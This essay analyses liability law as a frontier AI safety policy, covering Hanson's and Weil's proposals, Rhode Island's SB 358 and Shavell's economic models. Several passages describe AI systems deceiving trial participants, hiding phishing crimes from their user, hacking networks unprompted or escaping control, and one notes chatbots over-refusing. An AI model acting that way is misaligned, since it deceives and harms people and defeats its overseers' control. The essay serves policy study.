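# Liability as a frontier AI policy for people who disagree about the size of the risk

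## The argument and the legal terms it uses

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Governments could use it to make the developers of frontier AI more careful. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies train at great expense. Other tools for this purpose include mandatory safety tests, licences, taxes and bans. People who disagree about the dangers of advanced AI usually disagree about these tools as well. For example, someone who thinks the technology could end human civilisation may want a government licence to be required before each new model comes out, while someone who expects ordinary software with ordinary faults will see that requirement as delay and paperwork.

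Some economists and lawyers think liability can work without first settling how large the risk is. If developers must pay for the harm their systems cause, those with harmless systems will pay almost nothing and those with dangerous ones will pay a great deal, so legislators don't have to know in advance which kind will be built. The idea started on an economist's blog and in a law professor's articles. The Trump administration has since embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

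### Hanson's version and Weil's

The economist Robin Hanson published his version in 2023 in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system working on its own improvement finds a huge advance, gains ability very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but he dislikes policy that depends on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He prefers what he calls robust policies, which he expects to raise total welfare "for a wide range of parameter values". For foom, such a policy would help a lot if the risk is high and do little harm if it is low.

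Hanson proposed a special liability rule for certain AI-caused harms. Owners would have to pay for these harms however careful they had been. They would also pay extra damages, set by a formula that increases the amount the more an accident resembles the foom scenario, and they would have to carry insurance to ensure they could pay. Hanson offered this as a compromise. Once people agreed on the outline, he wrote, they could just argue over the numbers in the formula. They would probably still disagree widely about those numbers, since the more likely someone thinks foom is, the higher they will want them to be.

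Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argued for liability in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), a reply to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because norms around AI were still forming and nobody fully understood the technology. Weil saw the same uncertainty as a reason to use liability. Rules that require particular precautions impose costs from the start, and stricter rules impose more, so a legislature needs some agreement about the size of the danger before it can decide how strict to be. Because experts disagree so widely, he expects such rules to be either too weak to matter or so harsh that they backfire. Approval systems, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, have the same problem, because officials must separate acceptable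 risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree about them. Liability, in Weil's phrase, "scales automatically with risk", because developers pay for injuries that actually occur.

Both arguments favor liability, but for different reasons. Hanson's concerns how well the policy does under each forecast of the danger, while Weil's concerns what lawmakers have to know before they vote. A licensing office staffed by unusually good forecasters would do well on Hanson's test and badly on Weil's. A liability rule under which juries kept bankrupting harmless companies by mistake would need no prior consensus, but it would still be a bad policy.

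Taken together, the two versions rest on four claims:

1. Liability costs developers little if the risk is small.
2. Liability changes what developers do if the risk is large.
3. Lawmakers need not settle which of these is the true situation before they act.
4. Sceptics and worried advocates can therefore both accept it.

The claims about cost rest on a developer's expected liability, which is the chance of having to pay damages multiplied by the amount. Suppose a system could do $1 billion of harm. If the chance is one in a million, the expected liability is $1,000, too little for an AI company to notice. If the chance is one in a hundred, it is $10 million, enough to matter to the company. Weil argues in the magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers should keep releasing products at about the same pace as before until their expected liability begins to rival the product's benefits,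 and that society should want them to slow down at that point.

The argument assumes that the developer can pay, that a court can identify it, and that its managers' estimate of the chance of harm is roughly right. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and the damages for a million deaths could exceed that. The fourth claim also depends on whether people will accept the bargain, so it could fail even if the economics were perfect.

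### What American law provides now

Tort law lets a person harmed by someone else's wrongful or dangerous conduct sue for money. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil explained that it covers almost every civil wrong other than a broken contract, including car crashes, punches, trespass, medical malpractice and faulty products. In the United States, judges have built most of it case by case. Judges rule on questions of law and juries on questions of fact, including the size of the award. An AI case might involve a pensioner who has never used a chatbot but loses their savings to a scam run by somebody else's AI system.

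People like that pensioner matter most to Weil's argument. An injured customer can complain, demand a refund or go to a competitor, but a stranger has no such leverage over the developer, and the product's price does not reflect the stranger's losses. Liability is meant to make the developer internalise those losses, which means bearing them and so taking them into account.

Negligence is the ordinary standard, and it makes people liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Weil lists what a plaintiff (the person who sues) has to prove in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another podcast interview. The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The breach was the factual cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it, and also the proximate cause, meaning that the connection was close enough for the law to recognise.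 And the plaintiff suffered actual harm. A well-known formula for the breach part treats a defendant as careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution the defendant skipped, P the probability of the harm that it would have prevented, and L the size of that harm. Courts rarely have the numbers to apply this literally.

Courts also look at fewer precautions than the formula might suggest. If a driver in an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects the same treatment for AI. A court will ask whether the developer skipped some established safety technique that would have prevented this particular injury, but will not consider whether anyone should have built or released the model. So if a developer does all the standard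 safety training and testing, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam, the developer probably owes nothing. Weil thinks that likely holds even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unreliable. He wants the law to change, and when he made this forecast in an interview in mid-2025, courts had decided very little about such cases.

Products liability is less strict than it looks. It applies to commercial sellers of products, and courts have usually classed software as a service, so many AI systems, especially free ones, may fall outside it. Where it does apply, the plaintiff must show a defect. Sellers are liable for manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the rest, regardless of the care they took, but AI models seldom fail in that way. A missing warning can also be a defect, but developers can easily add disclaimers. Most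 AI cases would concern design defects, where the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this test is close to negligence, because nobody is liable for failing to build a safer version that nobody yet knows how to build. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would go further by classing chatbots as consumer products and making providers liable for users' injuries even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

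Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. American courts apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and stay risky even when done carefully. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. A related rule covers wild animals, so the owner of a pet tiger pays if it injures a neighbour, no matter how good the fence was. Hanson uses strict liability because courts find it hard to judge the right level of care for unfamiliar activities, and AI is extremely unfamiliar. Weil uses it because of the gap in negligence law. If a model passes every known safety test and then, after release, breaks into a power company's network without being instructed to, the victims probably collect nothing from the developer under negligence. They would collect under strict liability, which gives a developer who foresees this a reason to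 hold the model back for six months until better tests exist.

Compensatory damages are money meant to make good the harm a plaintiff suffered. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Weil's running example is an AI system that a drug company uses to manage a clinical trial. Volunteers are scarce, and the system deceives and pressures people into taking part, which neither its makers nor its users wanted. If 100 participants fall ill and each suffers $100,000 of harm, compensatory damages come to $10 million. Weil would add punitive damages because a system that behaves like this might, in another setting, have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

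The alternative to liability is ex ante regulation, which means rules or approvals that apply before any harm occurs, such as a law forbidding a model's release until a government laboratory has checked whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer bears the cost of the check whether or not the model would have hurt anyone. By October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules of this kind, but experts doubted that existing US law covers AI agents that go rogue, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). If those experts are right, relying on lawsuits would require changing what people can sue for.

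### What proponents would have to change

Weil wants courts to treat the training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. He thinks existing doctrine supports this once a judge understands the risks, but he does not expect courts to do it by default, because most judges will find it odd to put a branch of software development in the same class as dynamite.

Punitive damages would require more legal change. Courts generally require proof that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents will involve neither. Judges also have constitutional concerns about punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that state courts could drop the malice requirement on their own authority, and that state or federal legislation could also remove it.

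Other parts of the plan need a statute. The abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the paper in which Weil first set out the scheme, lists compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, the payment of part of any punitive award into an AI safety fund, and a credible announcement of the new rules before the first case arises. The announcement matters because liability influences a developer's decision to release a model only if the developer already expects to pay, and courts can signal their views only by deciding cases, which takes years. Weil also wants legislators to state in any new safety regulation that compliance does not block lawsuits, because judges sometimes read a regulatory scheme as replacing tort law.

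Compulsory insurance fits poorly with the claim that lawmakers can act without settling the size of the risk. Weil accepts that a regulator would have to set the cover for each model by estimating the most harm it is likely to do. He calls the result a bit of a hybrid between liability and ex ante regulation. Punitive awards also require a jury to estimate a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury makes its own later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. That is a decent argument for preferring juries to licensing offices, but someone still has to estimate the risk. The claim about lawmakers is much stronger for ordinary injuries, because the court only has to measure harm that has already happened.

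### Rhode Island Senate Bill 358

The closest thing to a draft of the proposal is a bill that Weil helped design for Rhode Island. Senator Victoria Gu introduced it in the state Senate in February 2025 as SB 358, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House companion, H 5224. Under existing law, users are liable for harm they intended or could have anticipated when using an AI system. The sponsors wanted to address harm that the user neither intended nor carelessly allowed. They wrote in their announcement, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), that victims of such harm have little recourse against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

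The House companion, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes developers strictly liable for injuries to people other than the user if two conditions hold. First, the model's conduct caused the injury and would have amounted to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done the same. Second, neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with their copies and certain modified versions. It excludes defamation.

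Weil illustrates the test with a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or bank details), steals the identities of those who fall for them, and hides the evidence from the user. A human who did this would be committing crimes, so the conduct meets the first condition. The user asked for a business and had no way of finding out what the agent was doing, so the second condition holds as well. The victims can sue the developer. Under current Rhode Island law, they would first have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

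Fraud raises a further problem because it depends on what the wrongdoer knew and intended, and many people doubt that an AI system knows or intends anything. The drafters dealt with this through a rebuttable presumption, which a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. If a judge or jury finds that a person who behaved as the system did, in similar circumstances, would have had the relevant state of mind, the court presumes that the system had it too. The developer can bring evidence against the presumption in a particular case but cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states, so the court never has to decide whether they can have them.

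Developers have two defences against strict liability. The first is to prove that the model met the standard of care that applies to humans doing the same job. The second applies if the injury came from a "capabilities failure", the bill's term for a case where the model simply performed worse than the user expected and a human who performed that way would have done nothing wrong.

So the rule is milder than the one for dynamite. The developer's own care is irrelevant, but the developer is liable only if the AI system does something that would be wrongful if a human did it. In that respect the bill resembles the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, which courts cannot easily apply to AI because an AI system is not a legal person. The bill also creates no new liability for misuse. If a terrorist gets a model's help with a weapon, the new rule does not apply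 because the user intended the harm. Weil has said that he and the legislators chose to leave misuse out, and that it is much easier politically to defend holding developers responsible for things the user never wanted.

Legislators could vote for this bill whether they expect AI agents to steal many people's identities or none, because those who expect no thefts would also expect no lawsuits. The bill fits the argument well for harms of this size. But it lacks punitive damages for near misses and an insurance requirement, the parts of the plan that Hanson and Weil designed for catastrophes, so we would have learned little about the worst cases even if the bill had been a great success in Rhode Island.

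The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended on 18 March 2025 that the bill be held for further study. Of two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) shows no votes on the bill, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June 2025. Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, a new *Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which had no Senate counterpart. This broader version dropped the size threshold, so it covered anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system, and it let injured users as well as strangers sue. In return, the two defences would now defeat ordinary negligence claims too, so a developer whose model performed as well as a careful human would have been safer from lawsuits than under current law.

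The trade association TechNet (2026) and the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the new bill. On 26 March, the committee again recommended further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). The bill failed when the session ended, Castro (2026) reported in July in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*. As of December 2026, neither version is law.

In the same session the governor signed three laws on particular uses of AI. Companion chatbots must have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, AI may not practise therapy, and healthcare providers must tell patients when AI documents a visit. These are ex ante rules, which are supposed to need more agreement than liability does. Yet legislators found it easier to agree on narrow rules for specific products than on a general right to sue. One small state is weak evidence, though, and Weil attributed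 the bill's trouble in 2025 to the ordinary reasons most legislation stalls.

Members of Congress have since proposed AI liability laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Days later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

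## Why the cost of liability follows the risk, and whose estimate counts

All of these bills would make accidents more expensive for AI developers, in the hope that developers would then spend more on preventing them. The standard economic model of that decision comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm can spend money on care, and the more it spends, the less likely an accident becomes, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Call the spending x, the chance of an accident p(x) and the size of the harm H. Society does best when the firm picks the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

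x + p(x) × H

The total cost of a risk is what the firm spends on care plus the harm expected despite that care. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

Without liability, a selfish firm would care only about x and spend nothing. Under strict liability it pays H whenever an accident happens, so it wants to minimise the same sum that society does. Nobody has to tell the firm how dangerous its product is or what to do about it. This assumes for now that victims always sue and the firm can always pay.

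### A $100 million precaution

Suppose an AI company is about to release a system that could do $10 billion of harm, perhaps by breaking into a payments network. The company could spend $100 million on longer testing and repair, which would halve the chance of that harm.

If the chance is 0.01%, expected liability is $1 million. The programme would save the company half of that, $500,000, so the company skips it. If the chance is 5%, expected liability is $500 million, the programme saves $250 million, and the company buys it. The company breaks even at 2%, where the saving equals the programme's $100 million cost.

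If a law makes every developer buy the programme, the mandate costs $100 million in both worlds, because engineers and computing time cost the same whether or not the system is dangerous. The table shows the total cost to society under each rule, which is any spending on the programme plus the harm that remains likely.

| Chance of harm without the programme | Developer's choice under strict liability | Total cost under strict liability | Total cost under a mandate | Total cost with neither |
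|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | skips it | $1 million | $100.5 million | $1 million |
| 1% | skips it | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| 2% | could go either way | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 5% | buys it | $350 million | $350 million | $500 million |

No other rule beats strict liability in any row, which is what Hanson means by robust. The mandate does equally well if the chance is 2% or more, but it wastes almost $100 million if the chance is tiny.

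People can favour a mandate while unsure about the risk. The mandate saves $150 million if the risk is 5% and wastes $99.5 million if it is 0.01%, so someone who thinks the two equally likely should prefer it to having no rule. Someone who gives the 5% figure only one chance in five should oppose the mandate. Both could vote for strict liability without first settling their disagreement.

These sums leave out lawyers' fees and mistaken verdicts, which also cost harmless companies money. But Shavell points out that courts have to act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to check for compliance whether or not anyone does.

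### When one rule has to fit every firm

Shavell's own comparison of liability with regulation was about firms that differ in how much harm they would cause. His regulator knows the average harm but cannot tell one firm from another, so it requires the same care from all of them. In his numerical example, a firm's accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single requirement is $86.12 of care, the right amount for a firm in the middle of the range, but the safest firms should spend only about $69 and the most dangerous about $92.

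Liability lets each firm choose its own amount. In the example, liability does better than the uniform requirement even if firms have only $70,000 in assets and victims sue 65% of the time, but it does worse if those figures fall to $60,000 and 50%.

Liability loses some of its advantage in frontier AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they do it in broadly similar ways, so a single requirement can suit them all. But Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the average risk. Legislators dealing with AI can't agree whether the average is nearer to 0.01% or to 5%, so they could get the requirement wrong for every company at once.

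The journal version of Shavell's paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both generally works best. Where liability already makes the more dangerous firms careful, the legal minimum can be lower. In the working paper's example, if firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best minimum falls from $86.12 to $70 and affects only the safest firms.

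### Why a tax needs the answer in advance

Governments could also make developers bear the cost of the risk by taxing the computing power used in training, much as some tax carbon emissions. But someone has to set the rate before any harm occurs.

*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) uses oil tankers to show why it is hard to match a tax to the risk. The danger of a voyage depends on the strength of the hull and on the fishing and tourism nearby. A practical tax would leave out most of this and be based on the amount of oil, so the owner of a sturdy tanker would pay as much as the owner of a rusty one with the same cargo. Under liability, the government only has to measure the damage after a spill and doesn't have to estimate the danger of each voyage.

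Suppose two AI systems need the same amount of computing, but one carries $1 million of expected harm and the other $500 million. A tax set at the average expected harm would charge each developer $250.5 million. That would be ruinous for the safer system's developer and about half of what the other developer should pay. Worse, neither developer would have a reason to buy the $100 million programme, because buying it wouldn't change the bill.

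Taxes work better than liability when the harm is hard to trace and each unit of the activity is about equally harmful. Shavell suggests air pollution as a likely example. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, told AXRP that AI differs from climate change on both counts. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but one AI system may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. He also expects AI systems to injure particular people, who can often work out which system did it. People in AI safety call the extra cost of building a system that does what its makers intend an "alignment tax". Weil wants liability to work as a "misalignment tax" and hopes it will be larger than the alignment tax.

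He also doubts that a good tax on AI would help much, even if officials could design one. If they could measure a system's danger at release, they could simply decide whether to allow it. But a tax might still help when some victims don't sue. In Shavell's model, the best policy in that case is full liability plus a tax to cover the harm they don't sue over. Officials would need an estimate of the expected harm to set even that small tax.

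### The most optimistic developer

The example so far assumes that the company knows the true chance of harm, but real developers have to estimate it. Suppose the true chance is 5%, and five developers with equally dangerous systems estimate it at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Their average estimate is correct. But the developer at 1% skips the programme because it expects to save only $50 million, while the other four buy it.

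The optimistic developer also has the most reason to release. Suppose each system would earn its developer $300 million and be worth the same to society. The developer at 1% expects to pay $100 million in damages and keep $200 million. The one at 3% expects the programme and damages to cost $250 million together, so it releases its system too. The developer with the correct estimate expects costs of $350 million and holds its system back, as do the two pessimists. The public therefore gets two systems that should not have been released, and the developer most confident in its system's safety releases it without the programme.

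When several companies bid for the same oil field, the winner tends to be the one that overestimated the oil the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) apply the idea to liability. They argue that because liability works through companies' own judgement of the risk, the keenest developers could be those that judge their systems safest, "however irrationally". They also worry that careless practices at one company will weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful.

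The optimist would learn slowly from experience. If it released twenty such systems without the programme, it would have about one accident on average at the true rate. But even if its 1% estimate were right, it would have an 18% chance of at least one accident, so its managers could easily blame an accident on bad luck.

Shavell also considered mistaken firms, in an extension of his 1983 model where part of the harm depends on something only the regulator knows and firms have to guess. In his example the hidden part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and every firm assumes $10,000. If the truth is $20,000, the best policy is liability plus a fairly high minimum of care, $81. If the truth is $0, liability is enough, because firms are already more careful than they need to be. Shavell's firms all make the same mistake, which can be an overestimate or an underestimate. The winner's curse is worse because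 it can occur even when the industry as a whole estimates the risk correctly.

Van der Merwe and colleagues want the law to require key precautions from every company that builds sufficiently powerful systems, whatever the company thinks of the danger. That would bind even the developer who puts the risk at 1%. But lawmakers should require the $100 million programme only if they believe the chance of harm is above 2%, and liability was supposed to spare them that judgement. They would need much less agreement to require a cheap precaution. A $5 million test that also halved the chance of a $10 billion harm would be worth requiring at any risk above 0.1%.

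### Weil's replies

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar worry with Weil. Liability is a remedy for companies that understand the danger but wouldn't bear most of the harm, so it may not work on companies that are wrong about the danger.

Weil called this a fair criticism of liability on its own. His example was Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not really believe that AI could threaten human existence and so wouldn't worry much about being liable for it. But he thinks the incentives would be bad even if every company estimated the risk correctly. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion is an excellent bet for a company but a terrible one for the world.

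He relies on compulsory insurance to correct for companies that misjudge the risk. An insurer loses money when it underestimates risks, so it would judge them more cautiously than the company does, provided it could price the policy at all.

Weil also argues that regulators need to know more than courts do. To require the $100 million programme, officials have to know roughly how likely the harm is, what the programme costs, and that it works better than the alternatives. A court applying strict liability has to find out who caused the accident and how much damage it did. The leading laboratories don't know how to build reliably safe systems, and Weil doubts that Congress knows better. Knowledge is also the first of four factors in Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, which compares what the authorities and private parties know about a risky activity. The others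 are whether injurers could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil adds that developers who expect to be liable will probably adopt any precaution that clearly pays for itself, so a rule requiring it would add little. That is true of four of the five developers in the example, but van der Merwe and colleagues are worried about the fifth.

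Weil's point about knowledge is a good answer to anyone who thinks officials understand AI better than developers do. But the winner's curse can be a problem even if officials understand it no better. Suppose a licensing office takes the risk estimate of one of the five developers, chosen at random, and applies it to all five systems. Three times out of five, it would refuse all five releases, whereas under liability two always go ahead. The office would also make bigger mistakes, since if it drew the 1% estimate, it would let all five systems out without the programme.

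If the five systems are separate products, these differences cancel out, and society's expected loss is $250 million under either liability or the licensing office. But if the companies are competing for a single $300 million market and the most eager one takes it, the expected loss is $200 million under liability and only $50 million with the licensing office. So the objection is strongest where one reckless release matters about as much as five, as in a race to be first or a catastrophe that needs only one escaped system.

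Weil also concedes that none of these tools can prevent every accident. A developer might release a system that seemed safe given everything anyone could have known, but was in fact dangerous. He thinks only a ban on such systems would prevent this, and that a worldwide ban would be extraordinarily hard to enforce.

### Why negligence is less robust

Hanson and Weil both argue for strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to decide whether the company should have bought the programme, which depends on the same disputed chance of harm. Skipping the programme was careless if that chance was 5%, but sensible if it was 0.01%, in which case the victims get nothing.

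If everyone agreed on the chance, the choice of rule would not affect whether a company bought the programme. At 5%, a company facing a negligence rule would buy it for $100 million, because skipping it would mean $500 million in expected damages. The choice matters when people disagree. Suppose a developer is sure its system is safe, the system causes harm, and a jury decides that the developer's belief was reasonable. The developer would owe nothing under negligence, but it would have to pay for the harm under strict liability, which gives it a reason to check beforehand whether the system is safe.

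Negligence is also hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues in its summary of a model bill that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies make the design, training and safety choices inside their own laboratories. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, shares Hanson's concern that courts would struggle to judge reasonable care. Under negligence, judges and jurors might have to work through cutting-edge research. Porcaro was writing after an OpenAI system under test broke into at least four outside services, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches.

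However, courts can't apply strict liability to AI as an abnormally dangerous activity until they have decided that it is one. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because so few organisations can afford the computing. He sees the key issue as whether it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when developers take reasonable care. A judge who considers AI catastrophe to be science fiction might well decide that it doesn't. The outcome therefore still depends on someone's estimate of the risk, though a court would rule once on the whole activity instead of leaving the question to every jury. A legislature can remove the need for that ruling by writing strict liability into a statute, as the Rhode Island sponsors tried to do.

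### Whether negligence covers the decision to release

"Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", a July 2026 manuscript by Weil, develops his view that courts hearing negligence claims won't question the decision to release a system. He argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no known precaution would have stopped the accident, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court can't name anything the developer should have done.

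In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan says this is mistaken. Releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, and courts have said similar things about other products and activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

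Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely ask whether a drive was worth the danger to pedestrians. He attributes this to social norms, under which a good deal of unnecessary driving is acceptable, but the fact that nobody knows how to make a dangerous AI system safe is no excuse for releasing it.

Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its system's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI answered that it had tested the system thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous system because it couldn't make it safer.

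Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger legal argument. Judges usually give jurors a broad instruction to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nothing in it excludes the decision to release. But *Lance* concerned a drug too harmful for any patient. A frontier model that helps hundreds of millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster would be a much harder case, and no court has yet decided such a case.

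Neither answer makes negligence robust, though. If Weil is right, a developer can release a system with a 5% chance of disaster and owe nothing, as long as no known precaution would have helped. If Ramakrishnan is right, the jury has to weigh all the system's benefits against all its risks, as a licensing office would. The jury would do this later and with more evidence, but it would also know about the accident, which could easily make the risk look more obvious than it was.

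Ramakrishnan would make the jury's task easier in the clearest cases. If a system does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the victim's case could go to the jury without further proof of carelessness. The judge might also require the developer to prove that it had been careful. This is close to the Rhode Island bill, although a developer that convinced the jury it had been careful would still avoid liability.

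### Unpaid benefits and unwelcome evidence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because strict liability would make developers too cautious with useful products. A developer would pay for all the harm its system causes but be paid for only part of the good. One of his examples is a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, the developer will make the chatbot refuse far too often.

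The claim that liability costs little when the risk is small is less accurate for products with many users, because a tiny risk to each user can add up to a very large bill. Suppose a free health chatbot has 500 million users, and each user has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying because of it. That is 500 deaths a year, and at $10 million each the developer owes $5 billion. If the chatbot also saves 5,000 lives a year, society is far better off with it, but the developer earns nothing from saving them and might shut it down. The claim is more accurate for rare catastrophes, where a small chance of disaster means a small expected bill.

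Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should pay for valuable research and products directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than by excusing developers from paying for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the chatbot answers a medical question, since the developer would collect the subsidy either way and still pay for any harm. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular questions, and he doesn't expect any legislature to manage that. The Rhode Island bill's defence for systems that match a careful human may be a simpler fix, since it would cover a reasonable diagnosis that turned out to be wrong.

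Lawsuits may also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. Suppose an engineer writes a memo putting the chance of a disaster at 5%. In a negligence case, the victims' lawyers would want to use that memo against the company, so a cautious company might prefer that nobody wrote it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could address this by requiring companies to investigate and record the risks, making such records count as evidence of care, or replacing negligence with strict liability for certain kinds of risk.

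Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. The company would pay with or without the memo, so it would have a reason to find out whether the programme is worth buying. But proof that it knew about a danger can still bring punitive damages and push juries towards larger awards for pain and suffering. He concludes that government institutions or neutral outside experts need the power to make sure developers are investigating the risks properly. Like any mandate, these inspections would cost the same whether or not the systems were dangerous. But lawmakers would only have to agree that the risk is worth measuring, and a developer sure of its 1% might learn it was wrong before releasing anything.

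## Harms larger than the developer can pay

Limited liability means that a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe its debts. If a developer with $5 billion causes $200 billion of harm, the victims share $5 billion at most, and the shareholders lose no more than they would have in a $5 billion accident.

Someone too poor to pay the damages a court could order is judgment-proof. The term suggests a driver with no insurance and an empty bank account, but a very rich company is judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. Shavell worked out what this does to care in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm that can always pay chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × H. A firm with assets A pays either H or A, whichever is smaller, so it minimises

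x + p(x) × min(H, A)

If a developer can pay for all the harm an accident would cause, the limit on what it can pay doesn't affect its incentives. If the harm would exceed what it can pay, the developer still cares how likely the accident is, because a 5% chance of ruin is worse than a 1% chance. But it has no financial reason to care whether the accident would do twice as much damage as it can pay for or a thousand times as much.

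The company in the earlier example, which could spend $100 million on a programme to halve the chance of an accident, can lose no more than it has, say $10 billion. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, the programme is worth buying for both the company and society when the chance is above 2%. If the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the programme is worth buying for society at any chance above 0.02%, but the company still buys it only above 2%. At a 1% chance, the company skips the programme and society expects to lose $10 billion. A law requiring the programme would cut that to $5.1 billion, including the cost of the programme. So at some levels of risk, strict liability now does worse than a mandate.

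The limit on what a developer can pay matters a great deal for the bargain between sceptics and worried advocates. Liability rises with danger when the danger is that accidents are likely. Many of the people who fear advanced AI most are thinking of an accident that is fairly unlikely but enormous, such as an engineered pandemic. The developer's expected liability for such an accident can be thousands of times smaller than the expected harm. If the accident killed everyone, no court would be left to order payment. The developer's managers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but that reason doesn't reflect the loss of the other eight billion lives.

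Weil (2024), liability's leading advocate, accepts in *The limits of liability* that if smaller accidents of the same kind were unlikely to come first, developers would have too little incentive to prevent a harm too large for them to pay for. He hopes smaller accidents will come first, so that courts can award punitive damages in those cases.

### How much a developer has to lose

Larger developers can pay for larger harms. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that put the year's AI spending by big American technology companies above $700 billion. Companies that large could pay for accidents that would bankrupt a start-up many times over. But $700 billion is a year's spending by several companies together, and a court could not collect it from any one of them. Even the full sum would compensate for 70,000 deaths at $10 million each. At that rate, a pandemic that killed a million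 people would cost $10 trillion.

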